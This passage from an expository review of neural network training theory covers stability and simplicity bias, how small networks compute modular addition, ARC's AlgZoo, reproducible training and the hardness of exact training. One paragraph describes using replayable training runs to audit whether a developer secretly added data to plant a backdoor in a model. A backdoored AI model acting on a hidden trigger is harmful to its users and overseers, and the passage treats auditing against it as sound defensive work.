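*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) proves a bound of the same kind for several inputs and finds that larger steps lead to smoother functions, as they do with one input. But *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) reports that smoothness in this weighted sense becomes a poor guarantee of accuracy as inputs are added. The "curse of dimensionality" is the standard name for problems in which the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

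A unit that is active on very few examples can have very large weights without making the minimum unstable. Curvature is an average over the data, so a unit active on one example in a thousand adds about a thousandth of what it would add if it were equally strong on all of them. With one input variable, a single unit can isolate only the examples at either end of the range, but with many, most examples lie near the edge of the data in some direction, and a hyperplane can separate almost any of them from the rest. The network can then consist largely of units with large weights that each respond to a few examples, which the 2025 paper calls neural shattering.

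The paper illustrates this with networks of 1,024 units trained on 512 examples at a learning rate of 0.5. As the number of inputs rose from one to six, the training loss fell but the mean squared error, measured against the true function, rose. In runs with five inputs, increasing the learning rate left a larger share of units active on only a small part of the data, and the weights of the units that remained active grew. A developer can reasonably expect larger steps to remove spurious bends when a network has one input, but can't be as confident of this when it has 960, as ALVINN does.

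### Simpler functions first

Implicit bias also affects the order in which a network learns. When training starts from small weights, the loss often falls in sudden drops separated by long flat stretches. The flat stretches occur near saddle points, where the gradient is almost zero but moving in some directions would still lower the loss.

A case small enough to solve by hand has two features, each with its own pair of weights. The product of a pair is the strength with which the network uses that feature. The target strengths are 3 and 1, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors in the strengths. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If both weights in a pair are equal, a strength s with target c grows at the rate 2s(c − s). While s is small, this growth is exponential, at a rate proportional to c. If both strengths start at one millionth, the first is halfway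 to its target at time 2.5 and the second at time 6.9. The loss starts at 5 and stays near 0.5 for much of the time between those two points. If both strengths start at 0.5 instead, this plateau disappears.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) extends this pattern into a general method for networks with one hidden layer. The method treats each unit as either dormant or active. While the loss is flat, the dormant units turn towards the direction that would reduce it most. One of them then becomes active and grows, the network acquires a feature, and the loss drops as the active units adjust to one another. This repeats with the remaining dormant units. For networks of paired weights like the example, Kunin and colleagues prove that the method matches gradient descent with infinitely small steps as the starting weights approach zero. For other networks it is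 an approximation.

The method predicts the staircase by computing each next feature from the data and the features already learned. "Simple" here means having few active units. The network first adds whatever reduces the error most, which a person would not necessarily find simple. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers use several non-equivalent definitions of simplicity, such as slow variation across inputs or few flat regions. It lists movement from one saddle point to the next as a proposed reason why networks of many designs favour simple functions. It also raises the possibility that the random, finite steps of ordinary training erase some traces of the starting weights that infinitely small steps would preserve. If so, theories of the starting scale may overstate how long its influence lasts.

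*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts when a network will move on to a more complex function. It treats learning as compression, where the aim is to minimize the length of the function's description plus the length of the corrections it needs on the training data. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.2 bits of corrections per example, while a better rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The better rule gives a shorter total only beyond 10,000 examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved through the same sequence of features as an ideal compressor as the amount of data grew.

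This is consistent with the result that more data makes a network stop at a straight line, because in that case the true rule was linear and everything beyond it was noise. When the data contain a real but complicated pattern, more examples make the network more likely to learn it. ALVINN's reliance on grass fits this account, since a more complex rule would have reduced its training error only with enough examples of roads without grass.

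## Small networks whose learned algorithm has been worked out

Nobody can say in advance which mechanism a network should learn for steering a car or recognising a fish, so it is hard to know when an explanation is complete. Arithmetic tasks are easier because people already know algorithms for them. The best-studied case is addition modulo a prime. Researchers have worked out how trained networks compute it, what most of the hidden units contribute and, in part, why training arrives at that solution.

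### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by p. For example, 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

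Each number enters as a label, with one input set to 1 and the others to 0, so the input doesn't indicate that 5 comes after 4. The network turns each label into 128 learned numbers, called its embedding. Attention heads combine the two embeddings and pass the result to 512 ReLU units, which feed 113 scores, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest score.

The network soon got every training pair right but failed on most of the others. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

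Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. The method works as follows for 3 + 5 modulo 7:

1. The embedding places each number n on a circle at an angle of 360° · kn/p. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times that the sequence from 0 to p − 1 winds around the circle. With k = 1, the number 3 is at A = 154.3° and 5 is at B = 257.1°. The network represents these angles by their cosines and sines, (−0.90, 0.43) and (−0.22, −0.97).
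2. The attention heads and hidden units add the angles using trigonometric identities. The cosine of the sum is cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.62, and its sine is sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.78. These are the coordinates of 51.4°, the position of the number 1. Going past a full turn has the same effect as subtracting 7.
3. For each possible answer c, at angle C, the output weights compute cos(A + B − C). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder.
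4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the results.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to put the right answer first, but only by a small margin when p is large. With one frequency modulo 113, the right answer scores 1 and the runner-up scores 0.998. The trained network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the runner-up about 2.59.

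### The evidence for the circle method

Of the 56 possible frequencies modulo 113, only six had more than negligible strength in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of those. A weighted sum of five cosine waves, one for each frequency in use, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

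Nanda and colleagues then altered the trained network to see whether it depended on these frequencies.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 units by their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove all other frequencies from the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the 10 patterns of hidden activity that carry the five frequencies | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those 10 patterns | 5.27 |

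The last figure is worse than the loss of 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss sharply, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it. The explanation therefore passes both deletion tests, unlike the competing explanations of the four-unit network earlier. However, replacing the 433 units by their formulas raised the loss by about 3%, and the explanation leaves out 79 hidden units and some of the variation in the scores.

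Knowing the frequencies also let Nanda and colleagues track what the network learned before the late jump. At points during training, they measured how well it did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training data without them. For about 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the circle method gradually took over, although test accuracy hardly changed. The jump came afterwards, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

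Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a technique that discourages complicated solutions). However, Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, got the same late jump from plain gradient descent with no regularisation, using a simpler network and squared error as the loss. Weight decay is therefore not necessary for grokking in general.

### Explicit weights for one hidden layer

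Gromov's network has one hidden layer and no attention heads, and he wrote down weights that solve the task. Each hidden unit has a frequency k and two starting angles, or phases, φ₁ and φ₂. For the inputs n and m and a possible answer q, define three angles:

- A = 360° · kn/p + φ₁
- B = 360° · km/p + φ₂
- C = 360° · kq/p + φ₁ + φ₂

The unit's input weights give it the total cos A + cos B. It squares this total instead of applying ReLU, and its output weight for the answer q is cos C.

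Squaring provides the multiplication that the circle method needs, because (cos A + cos B)² contains the term 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). Multiplying by cos C then produces ½cos(A + B − C). The phases cancel in A + B − C, so this part peaks at the right answer for every unit. All the other parts still contain phases, so they average out if the phases vary enough from unit to unit, leaving only the peak.

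Gromov drew the phases at random, which requires many units, but six are enough if the phases are chosen carefully. The table gives an unpublished calculation for 3 + 5 modulo 7, with k = 1 and q = 1, the correct answer.

| φ₁ | φ₂ | Total | Squared | Output weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | −1.12 | 1.26 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 60° | 240° | −1.56 | 2.43 | 0.99 | 2.40 |
| 120° | 120° | 1.03 | 1.06 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
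| 180° | 0° | 0.68 | 0.46 | −0.62 | −0.29 |
| 240° | 240° | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.01 |
| 300° | 120° | 0.88 | 0.78 | −0.37 | −0.28 |

The contributions add up to 3. For any inputs and any possible answer, the six units together give exactly 3cos(360° · (n + m − q)/7), though no single unit does. Gromov found that training approximately reproduced his weights, including the rule that the output phase is φ₁ + φ₂, and tuned the phases so that the unwanted parts cancelled more fully than they do with random phases.

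The same weights work with ReLU, but Gromov needed more units for perfect accuracy. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for any odd prime, the chance that a network of ReLU units with random phases gives the right answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows. This works because σ(z) = ½z + ½|z|, and |z| rises on both sides of zero, much as z² does. Averaged over all phases, a ReLU unit contributes about 0.135 · cos(A + B − C) to a score, compared with 0.5 · cos(A + B − C) for a squaring unit.

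### Why each unit ends on one frequency

The explicit weights show what a solution looks like but not why training finds it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, using networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units, trained to add modulo 23. By the end of training, each unit used a single frequency. Together the units covered all 11 possible frequencies, with their phases spread evenly around the circle.

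He and colleagues tested whether the network depended on the bend in ReLU by changing the activation function after training. The network still got every answer right with |z| or z², but accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly the same as guessing, with z or z³, whose graphs have no such bend.

At the start of training, a unit's random weights are a mixture of all 11 frequencies. He et al. show that, when the starting weights are small, these frequencies grow independently. How fast each one grows depends on its current size and on how far the unit's output phase is from the value the solution requires. Training corrects the phase, and the frequency that started with the best combination of size and phase comes to dominate the unit. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism.

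A small initial advantage is enough for one frequency to dominate because a frequency grows faster as it gets larger. For a squaring unit with the right phases, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of the frequency's size. If two frequencies start at sizes 0.012 and 0.010 and each grows at a rate equal to the square of its size, they reach 0.30 and 0.05 by time 80, so the larger goes from 1.2 times the size of the smaller to six times.

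With this result, one can predict a unit's final frequency from its starting weights, whereas Huang's theory of one-input networks describes the possible solutions but not which one a run will reach. The detailed proofs cover squaring units early in training, and the cleanest experiments train on all the pairs, so the prediction is less certain for ordinary ReLU training on a sample of them.

### Clock and pizza

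Networks trained on this task can add the angles in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method described by Nanda and colleagues the clock. It multiplies sines and cosines of the two inputs, which attention heads can do. They also trained a transformer with constant attention, which leaves the multiplication to the ReLU units. They found that this transformer used a different method, which they call the pizza.

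The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same remainder have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer, much as a direction picks out a slice of pizza. The midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart on the circle, and this weakens the signal. With w = 360° · k/p, the two methods give these scores for an answer c:

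- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

For addition modulo 7 with k = 1, the extra factor is 1 for 3 + 3, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 0 + 3. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the method cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8.

Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on addition modulo 59. When they isolated a single circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for 75%. This network got 33% of the answers right with one circle and 91% with three. The extra circles helped because pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. The network with ordinary attention got every answer right with just three circles. Changing the strength of attention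 or the width of the network could change which method it learned, and some networks contained several imperfect versions of the pizza method.

Networks with one hidden layer share the pizza's weakness. In the networks that He and colleagues studied, both inputs use the same weights, so φ₁ = φ₂, and the factor for squaring units is cos²(w(a − b)/2). Multiplying out gives

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)) = ½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c)).

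The scores therefore have false peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true one. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the true peak is at 1 and the false ones are at 6 and 3. Larger weights widen the gap between the true peak and the false ones, until the network gives the right answer nearly all the probability.

### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock, pizza and simpler networks all follow the same general plan, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. With the exact theorem, a number below 91 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. If the remainder is 3 when the number is divided by 7, there are 13 candidates (3, 10, 17 and so on). Of these, only 10 has a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

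A ReLU unit can narrow down the candidate answers even when the modulus is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. A unit that follows a cosine wave is active only on part of the circle, so its activity favours some answers over others. Units with another frequency favour a different set, and the right answer is the one that all the frequencies favour. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus p. By their formula, six random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer modulo 113 leads every other answer by more than 0.6. For a modulus of one million, 13 frequencies give the same chance of a lead of more than 1.3.

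They tested the plan on networks of one to four layers, with prime and composite moduli. They could replace the units in the simpler networks with fitted waves and keep 100% test accuracy. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) offers the related hypothesis that the networks all approximate the same map from pairs of angles to their sum, but break it into different intermediate steps.

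These results show that the methods share a common structure, but the difference between clock and pizza still matters for some purposes. Someone who removes circles from a network needs to know which method it uses, because the removal makes a pizza network, but not a clock network, fail on pairs that are far apart. McCracken and colleagues also do not know why networks with one hidden layer and fixed input labels learn all the available frequencies, while adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful.

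Networks with perfect accuracy can still differ internally on other tasks too. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time. They were trained to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and all 30 were 100% accurate. By a fixed test, the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

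A mechanism may also look complicated because the analyst is using the wrong coordinates. Gromov's network learned to multiply modulo p, but he could not find a formula for its weights. Later studies found that networks for this task seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern becomes simple if each number is relabelled by its discrete logarithm. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and the exponent is its discrete logarithm. Since 5 is 3⁵ and 6 is 3³, multiplying them means adding 5 and 3 to get 8, which is equivalent to 2 because the powers repeat every six steps. The answer is 3² = 2, the remainder when 30 is divided by 7. With the numbers relabelled this way, the transformer's embedding contained only a few frequencies, and its hidden units fell into clear groups, as they do for addition.

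### AlgZoo and a stricter standard

Nanda and colleagues' transformer has more than 200,000 weights, but much smaller networks can be harder to explain. *AlgZoo*, a collection released in 2026 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights.

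ARC's standard is stricter than those in the work on modular addition. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the network's activity and tested them by removing parts. Gromov wrote down weights and compared them with trained ones. ARC requires what it calls a mechanistic estimate, a calculation that deduces from the weights how accurate the network is, without running it on sample inputs. ARC judges such an estimate in two ways:

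- **Error for a given amount of computing.** The estimate should come as close to the true accuracy as random testing does for the same amount of computing.
- **Surprise accounting.** This counts, in bits, every check in the explanation that could have come out differently, plus whatever the explanation leaves surprising about the result. ARC speaks of full understanding when the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

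The networks that ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks with ReLU units.

| Numbers in the list | Hidden units | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 units) |

For two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The hand-built network reads the first number, x, and sets its two units to σ(x) and σ(−x). After the second number, y, the units hold σ(y − x) and σ(x − y), so the active unit shows which number is smaller. The trained network works in nearly the same way. Its function is linear within each of several regions, and in two of them the weights on the two numbers should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,000. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about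 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons in four regions, and 22 for the near-equality in the other two.

Checking every region is impractical for longer lists because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the network with 432 weights, ARC could approximately explain five of the 16 units. Two together keep track of the largest number so far. Each of the other three finds the largest number, either among all the inputs so far or with one recent input left out, and subtracts the latest input. These quantities are useful because when the input left out is the largest, the largest of the rest is the second-largest overall. Most of the remaining 11 units are densely connected, and ARC could not match them to units in its hand-built network.

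ARC also could not turn this partial account into an estimate of the network's accuracy that competes with random testing. Running the network on 10,000 random lists measures its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would regard matching random testing on most of its larger models as a major breakthrough.

The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Modular addition has a symmetry in which adding 1 to one input and subtracting 1 from the other never changes the answer. Sines and cosines fit this structure, so a single formula describes hundreds of units. Nobody has found a comparable formula for the task of finding the second-largest number. The explanation of modular addition might not satisfy ARC either, since the experiments run the network on its inputs and the proofs describe idealised weights rather than the exact ones training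 found.

In a talk on 31 August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described models the size of the larger AlgZoo networks as uninterpreted and proposed the same intermediate target of estimating a model's loss without samples, at least as accurately as sampling does with the same computing budget.

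## Repeatable training and controlled training

Researchers worked out how networks add modulo 113 only after training had produced those networks. Huang's second question is about how to determine the result of training in advance. In *On the Principles of ReLU Networks with One Hidden Layer*, he writes that people who don't know the possible solutions can adjust the weights only "intuitively and stochastically", which leaves the result uncertain. He wants a deterministic procedure instead, but "deterministic" can mean several things. Engineers can already make even large training runs repeat exactly, but this does very little to provide the control Huang wants.

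### Four meanings of "deterministic"

A deterministic training procedure could guarantee any of the following:

- the same weights on every run
- the lowest possible loss on the training data
- a specified function, with the output for every input chosen in advance
- a specified mechanism, with the way of computing those outputs chosen as well

Small networks from earlier sections show that training can guarantee one of these without guaranteeing another. When the three-weight network starts inactive at its only training point, every run ends with the same weights, but they do not fit the point. A method that guaranteed zero loss on the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) could still return either the joined line or the one-bend line. A method that guaranteed the function |x| between −1 and 1 could return either of two networks whose units compute different functions.

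A developer can control training without making it repeatable. If ten training runs produce networks with different weights, but all ten compute the function the developer wanted, the developer has controlled the function, which is enough for many purposes.

Huang trained his networks with plain back-propagation from random starting weights, so the uncertainty in his experiments comes from the choice of those weights and of settings such as the learning rate. If he had saved one set of starting weights and rerun the same program on the same computer, he would probably have got the same broken line. He still could not have chosen the line, because the implicit bias of training determines which of the functions that fit the data a network learns from given starting weights.

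### Where runs diverge

Starting weights are the most obvious source of differences between runs. The order of the data is another, since most programs shuffle the examples and then update the weights after each small batch. Many programs also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one unit. Programs that train on images often shift or flip them at random.

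A program draws all these random choices from a number generator, and the seed determines what the generator produces. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same seed produces different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) and an Apple GPU. On an NVIDIA GPU, the numbers also depend on how the program divides the work. Adding or removing GPUs often changes the order of the data.

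Parallel arithmetic can make runs differ even when all the random choices are the same. Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits, about 16 in the common double-precision format. As a result, the order of additions matters:

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 0.

Near 10²⁰, the numbers that double precision can store are 16,384 apart, so the computer rounds −10²⁰ + 1 to −10²⁰.

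A gradient is a sum of many terms, and a GPU splits the work among many processors. In the fastest arrangement, each processor adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions can change from run to run. The resulting differences are tiny. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) cites tests on NVIDIA's H100 GPU in which the results varied by at most about 3 millionths per element for one common operation and about 5 millionths for another.

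### Making a run repeat exactly

To repeat a run on the same machine, a developer fixes the seed and forces the additions into a set order. This slows training because processors must wait their turn. The slowdown is especially large in the backward pass of attention, the part of back-propagation that computes gradients for a language model's attention heads. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fixed order lowers the speed of this operation by up to 37.9%. It then rearranges the work so that processors spend less time waiting, which makes the ordered version up to 1.28 times as fast as before. Most other operations in training a language model already add up their terms in a fixed order, or can do so with little slowdown.

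Other reported overheads vary widely. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports about 1% overhead from replacing the one unordered operation in a small network, compared with 20–30% from switching on the general deterministic mode of the software library PyTorch. The method also computes the starting weights from a fixed formula, so they need no seed. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% in matrix multiplication speed, in software that runs language models rather than training them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, describes deterministic operations throughout training with "minimal performance overhead".

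Getting identical results on different kinds of machines is much harder. One processor may compute a × b + c in a single step and round once, while another multiplies, rounds, adds and rounds again. Some chips also treat extremely small numbers as zero. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn wrote software that handles each such case the same way on different machines. They used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

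| Training software | One machine | Six machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit numbers | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| Reproducible, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit, with a checksum of the weights at every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

Donaghy and colleagues summarize the slowdown from reproducibility as a factor of about 5, based on comparing the 8-bit version without checksums to 16-bit PyTorch on six machines. When both use 16-bit numbers, reproducible training is 8.8 times slower on six machines and 12.2 times slower on one. The released run computed a checksum at every step, which made it about 6.7 times slower than PyTorch.

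With repeatable training, anyone can replay a single training step on a much smaller computer, even one with a different kind of processor, and check that the result matches the published run exactly. Many people could verify the whole run by checking different steps. This would reveal whether the developer had secretly added data, for instance to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. But such an audit only shows how the weights were produced, so it would not detect a backdoor that came from data the developer had published.

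Exact repetition also helps developers find faults. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions sudden jumps in the loss, whose numerical causes are easier to find when the run can be repeated. Donaghy and colleagues had a similar problem while developing Open-1B. After about 2,000 steps, the gradients in the first block of the network grew to more than 1,000 while the other blocks trained normally. By replacing one component at a time, they ruled out the attention method, the order of additions, the data order and the learning rate, and traced the fault to how the program rounded weights to 8 bits. Although their software was built for reproducibility, the run still failed, and an exact repeat would have failed in the same way.

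### One changed weight

The effect of a tiny difference between training runs depends on when it occurs. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks to classify small photographs into ten categories. The two networks in a pair had the same starting weights, data order and random image changes, and ran in deterministic mode, so without interference they ended up identical. The researchers slightly changed one network in each pair at a chosen point in training, then let both finish.

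Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to lead the two networks to different solutions. The same changes had a much smaller effect by 0.5% of the way through training (step 125 of 25,000 in the standard runs). Halfway through, only very large changes separated the networks. Rounding differences also begin in the first steps, so they could plausibly separate two runs that share a seed.

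Kwok and colleagues measured the separation by averaging the weights of the two finished networks in various proportions and recording how far the loss rose in between, a rise they call a barrier. A barrier can appear just because the two networks have the same units in a different order, so they reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as they could. The barriers did not shrink. They infer that the networks compute different functions, although they can't rule out that a better matching method would remove the barriers.

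The separation barely showed in the networks' accuracy. Across all the training settings tested, the changed networks averaged between 88% and 90% on test photographs. But the activity of the last block differed more when the change came earlier or was larger. Combining the outputs of the two networks also improved accuracy more when their activity differed more, which suggests that they made mistakes on different photographs. These measurements show that the networks process photographs differently but do not identify the mechanism either one uses.

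A wider and shallower network was the most stable of those tested, and Kwok and colleagues suspect this is because its training is closer to lazy training. Increasing the learning rate more gradually at the start also improved stability. Even with these measures combined, training was still sensitive at the start. Networks already trained on another task were usually much more stable, but for some language models, more pre-training made the later training less stable.

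### The same language model with ten seeds

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. All trained on the same collection of English text for 143,000 steps. Each run's seed determined both the starting weights and how the program shuffled and packed the text, so a difference between two runs could come from either.

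Models trained from different seeds had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests but often gave different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they gave the same answer to 62.5% of them. Near step 1,000, κ had been higher, at about 0.7. The researchers suggest that the models were all giving the same default wrong answers at that point.

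They also tested how easily a simple classifier could read grammatical and other information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal activity. The results were similar for all seeds, which suggests that the models held much the same information. But models can hold the same information and use it differently, so the test does not show that they share a mechanism.

Two of the ten largest models had loss spikes during training and ended with far lower accuracy than the others. A developer who had fixed the seed of either run could have reproduced the bad model perfectly. Statistics of the weights showed that the two runs were going wrong long before their test scores fell, but the researchers could not reliably predict final accuracy from those statistics until at least step 120,000. A developer would therefore have had to complete most of the training before this method gave a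 reliable warning.

### One task, several algorithms

Recurrent networks show more directly that repeated training can produce different mechanisms, because researchers can follow how their activity changes over time. *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021) begins with a network of two units and four weights. The network's state is a pair of numbers x, which changes at the rate −x + W·tanh(x), where W holds the weights and tanh is a smooth S-shaped activation function. The task was to move the state from (1, 0) to (0, 1) by time 10.

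Training from 10,000 random starts gave several kinds of solution. In one, the state settles near the target. In another, it follows a loop that passes near the target. In a third, it passes through the target and then decays to zero. A test at time 10 cannot distinguish them because the differences show only afterwards.

The researchers then trained 400 networks with 20 to 50 units on each of three harder tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses, "Ready" and "Set", and must reproduce the interval between them by producing its own pulse the same number of steps after "Set". Training used intervals of 20 to 50 steps, and all the networks learned to reproduce them.

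One network did this by counting down from 50 as soon as Ready arrived. Set moved the count back to an earlier point, and the network responded when the count ran out. In another, the activity cycled after Ready, and Set moved it onto a separate path that led to the response. Both methods work on the training intervals, but when the interval is much longer than 50 steps, the countdown runs out before Set arrives and the network responds too early. Four types of solution accounted for 93% of the 400 networks. Turner and colleagues could predict a network's type from its activity on ordinary training intervals better than chance, but far from perfectly.

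The design of the network changed how often each type of solution appeared. The most common solution in a more elaborate kind of recurrent network never appeared among the 400 simpler ones. The task also mattered. On a fourth task, in which the network had to add up one of two signals depending on the context, solutions differed only in degree. Turner and colleagues suspect that a task allows less variety in methods if it requires a meaningful output at every moment rather than only at the end.

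*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found different internal structures in networks trained on the same task with the same loss. It recommends checking any proposed mechanism in several independent runs, because a mechanism found in one run may not appear in others. Fixing the seed prevents this check, because every repeat gives the same network.

Even training with many different seeds may miss rare solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to look for them by training networks one after another and penalizing each new one if a linear formula can predict its activity from that of the earlier networks. Networks trained normally on the paper's tasks tend to store information in steady or slowly changing states. The later networks stored it in constantly changing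 activity, and some did better under difficult conditions that the training data had not covered.

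## Computing the weights instead of training them

A developer who cannot predict where gradient descent will end could instead compute the weights by a procedure with a known outcome. This is the most literal answer to Huang's second question, and it works when the desired function is already written down. Computing the weights from data is harder because, in the worst case, no known fast method can find the best weights for a one-hidden-layer network of a given size, even with two inputs.

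### Why exact training is hard

The exact training problem is to decide whether a network with k hidden ReLU units can fit n labelled examples with a total error below a given limit. For a single unit with an output weight of 1, the weights are easy to find if the unit can fit every example exactly. Where the label y is positive, w·x + b must equal y, and where the label is 0, w·x + b must be 0 or less. Computers solve such linear equations and inequalities quickly. If no exact fit exists, the unit may do best by staying inactive on some examples and fitting the others, and the difficulty is in working out which examples to fit.

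In the late 1980s, Blum and Rivest proved that training is NP-complete for a tiny network of step units, which output only 0 or 1. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) explains that the task is equivalent to separating the examples with two hyperplanes. Three later papers cover ReLU networks: *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018), *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023), and *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022). An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete problem of finding small circuits. The number of examples can grow in every row of the table.

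| Network | What else grows | Goal | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden step units and one output | inputs | no errors | NP-complete |
| One ReLU | inputs | smallest squared error | NP-hard, even approximately |
| Two ReLUs | inputs | zero error | NP-hard |
| Two inputs, one output | hidden ReLUs | zero error | NP-hard |
| Two inputs, two outputs | hidden ReLUs | zero error | ∃ℝ-complete |

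Froese and Hertrich's proof for two inputs uses a shape they call a levee. For example, the four units

σ(x₂ + 2) − σ(x₂ + 1) − σ(x₂ − 1) + σ(x₂ − 2)

give 0 when x₂ is below −2, rise to 1 at −1, stay there until 1 and return to 0 at 2. Other levees cross the plane at an angle. Froese and Hertrich place data points so that four units can fit them only by forming a levee in one of a fixed list of directions. They then combine many levees so that an exact fit exists only if a logic puzzle, already known to be NP-complete, has a solution. Since this result holds for zero error, a fast method could not even guarantee an error within a fixed multiple of the smallest possible one, because any multiple of zero is zero.

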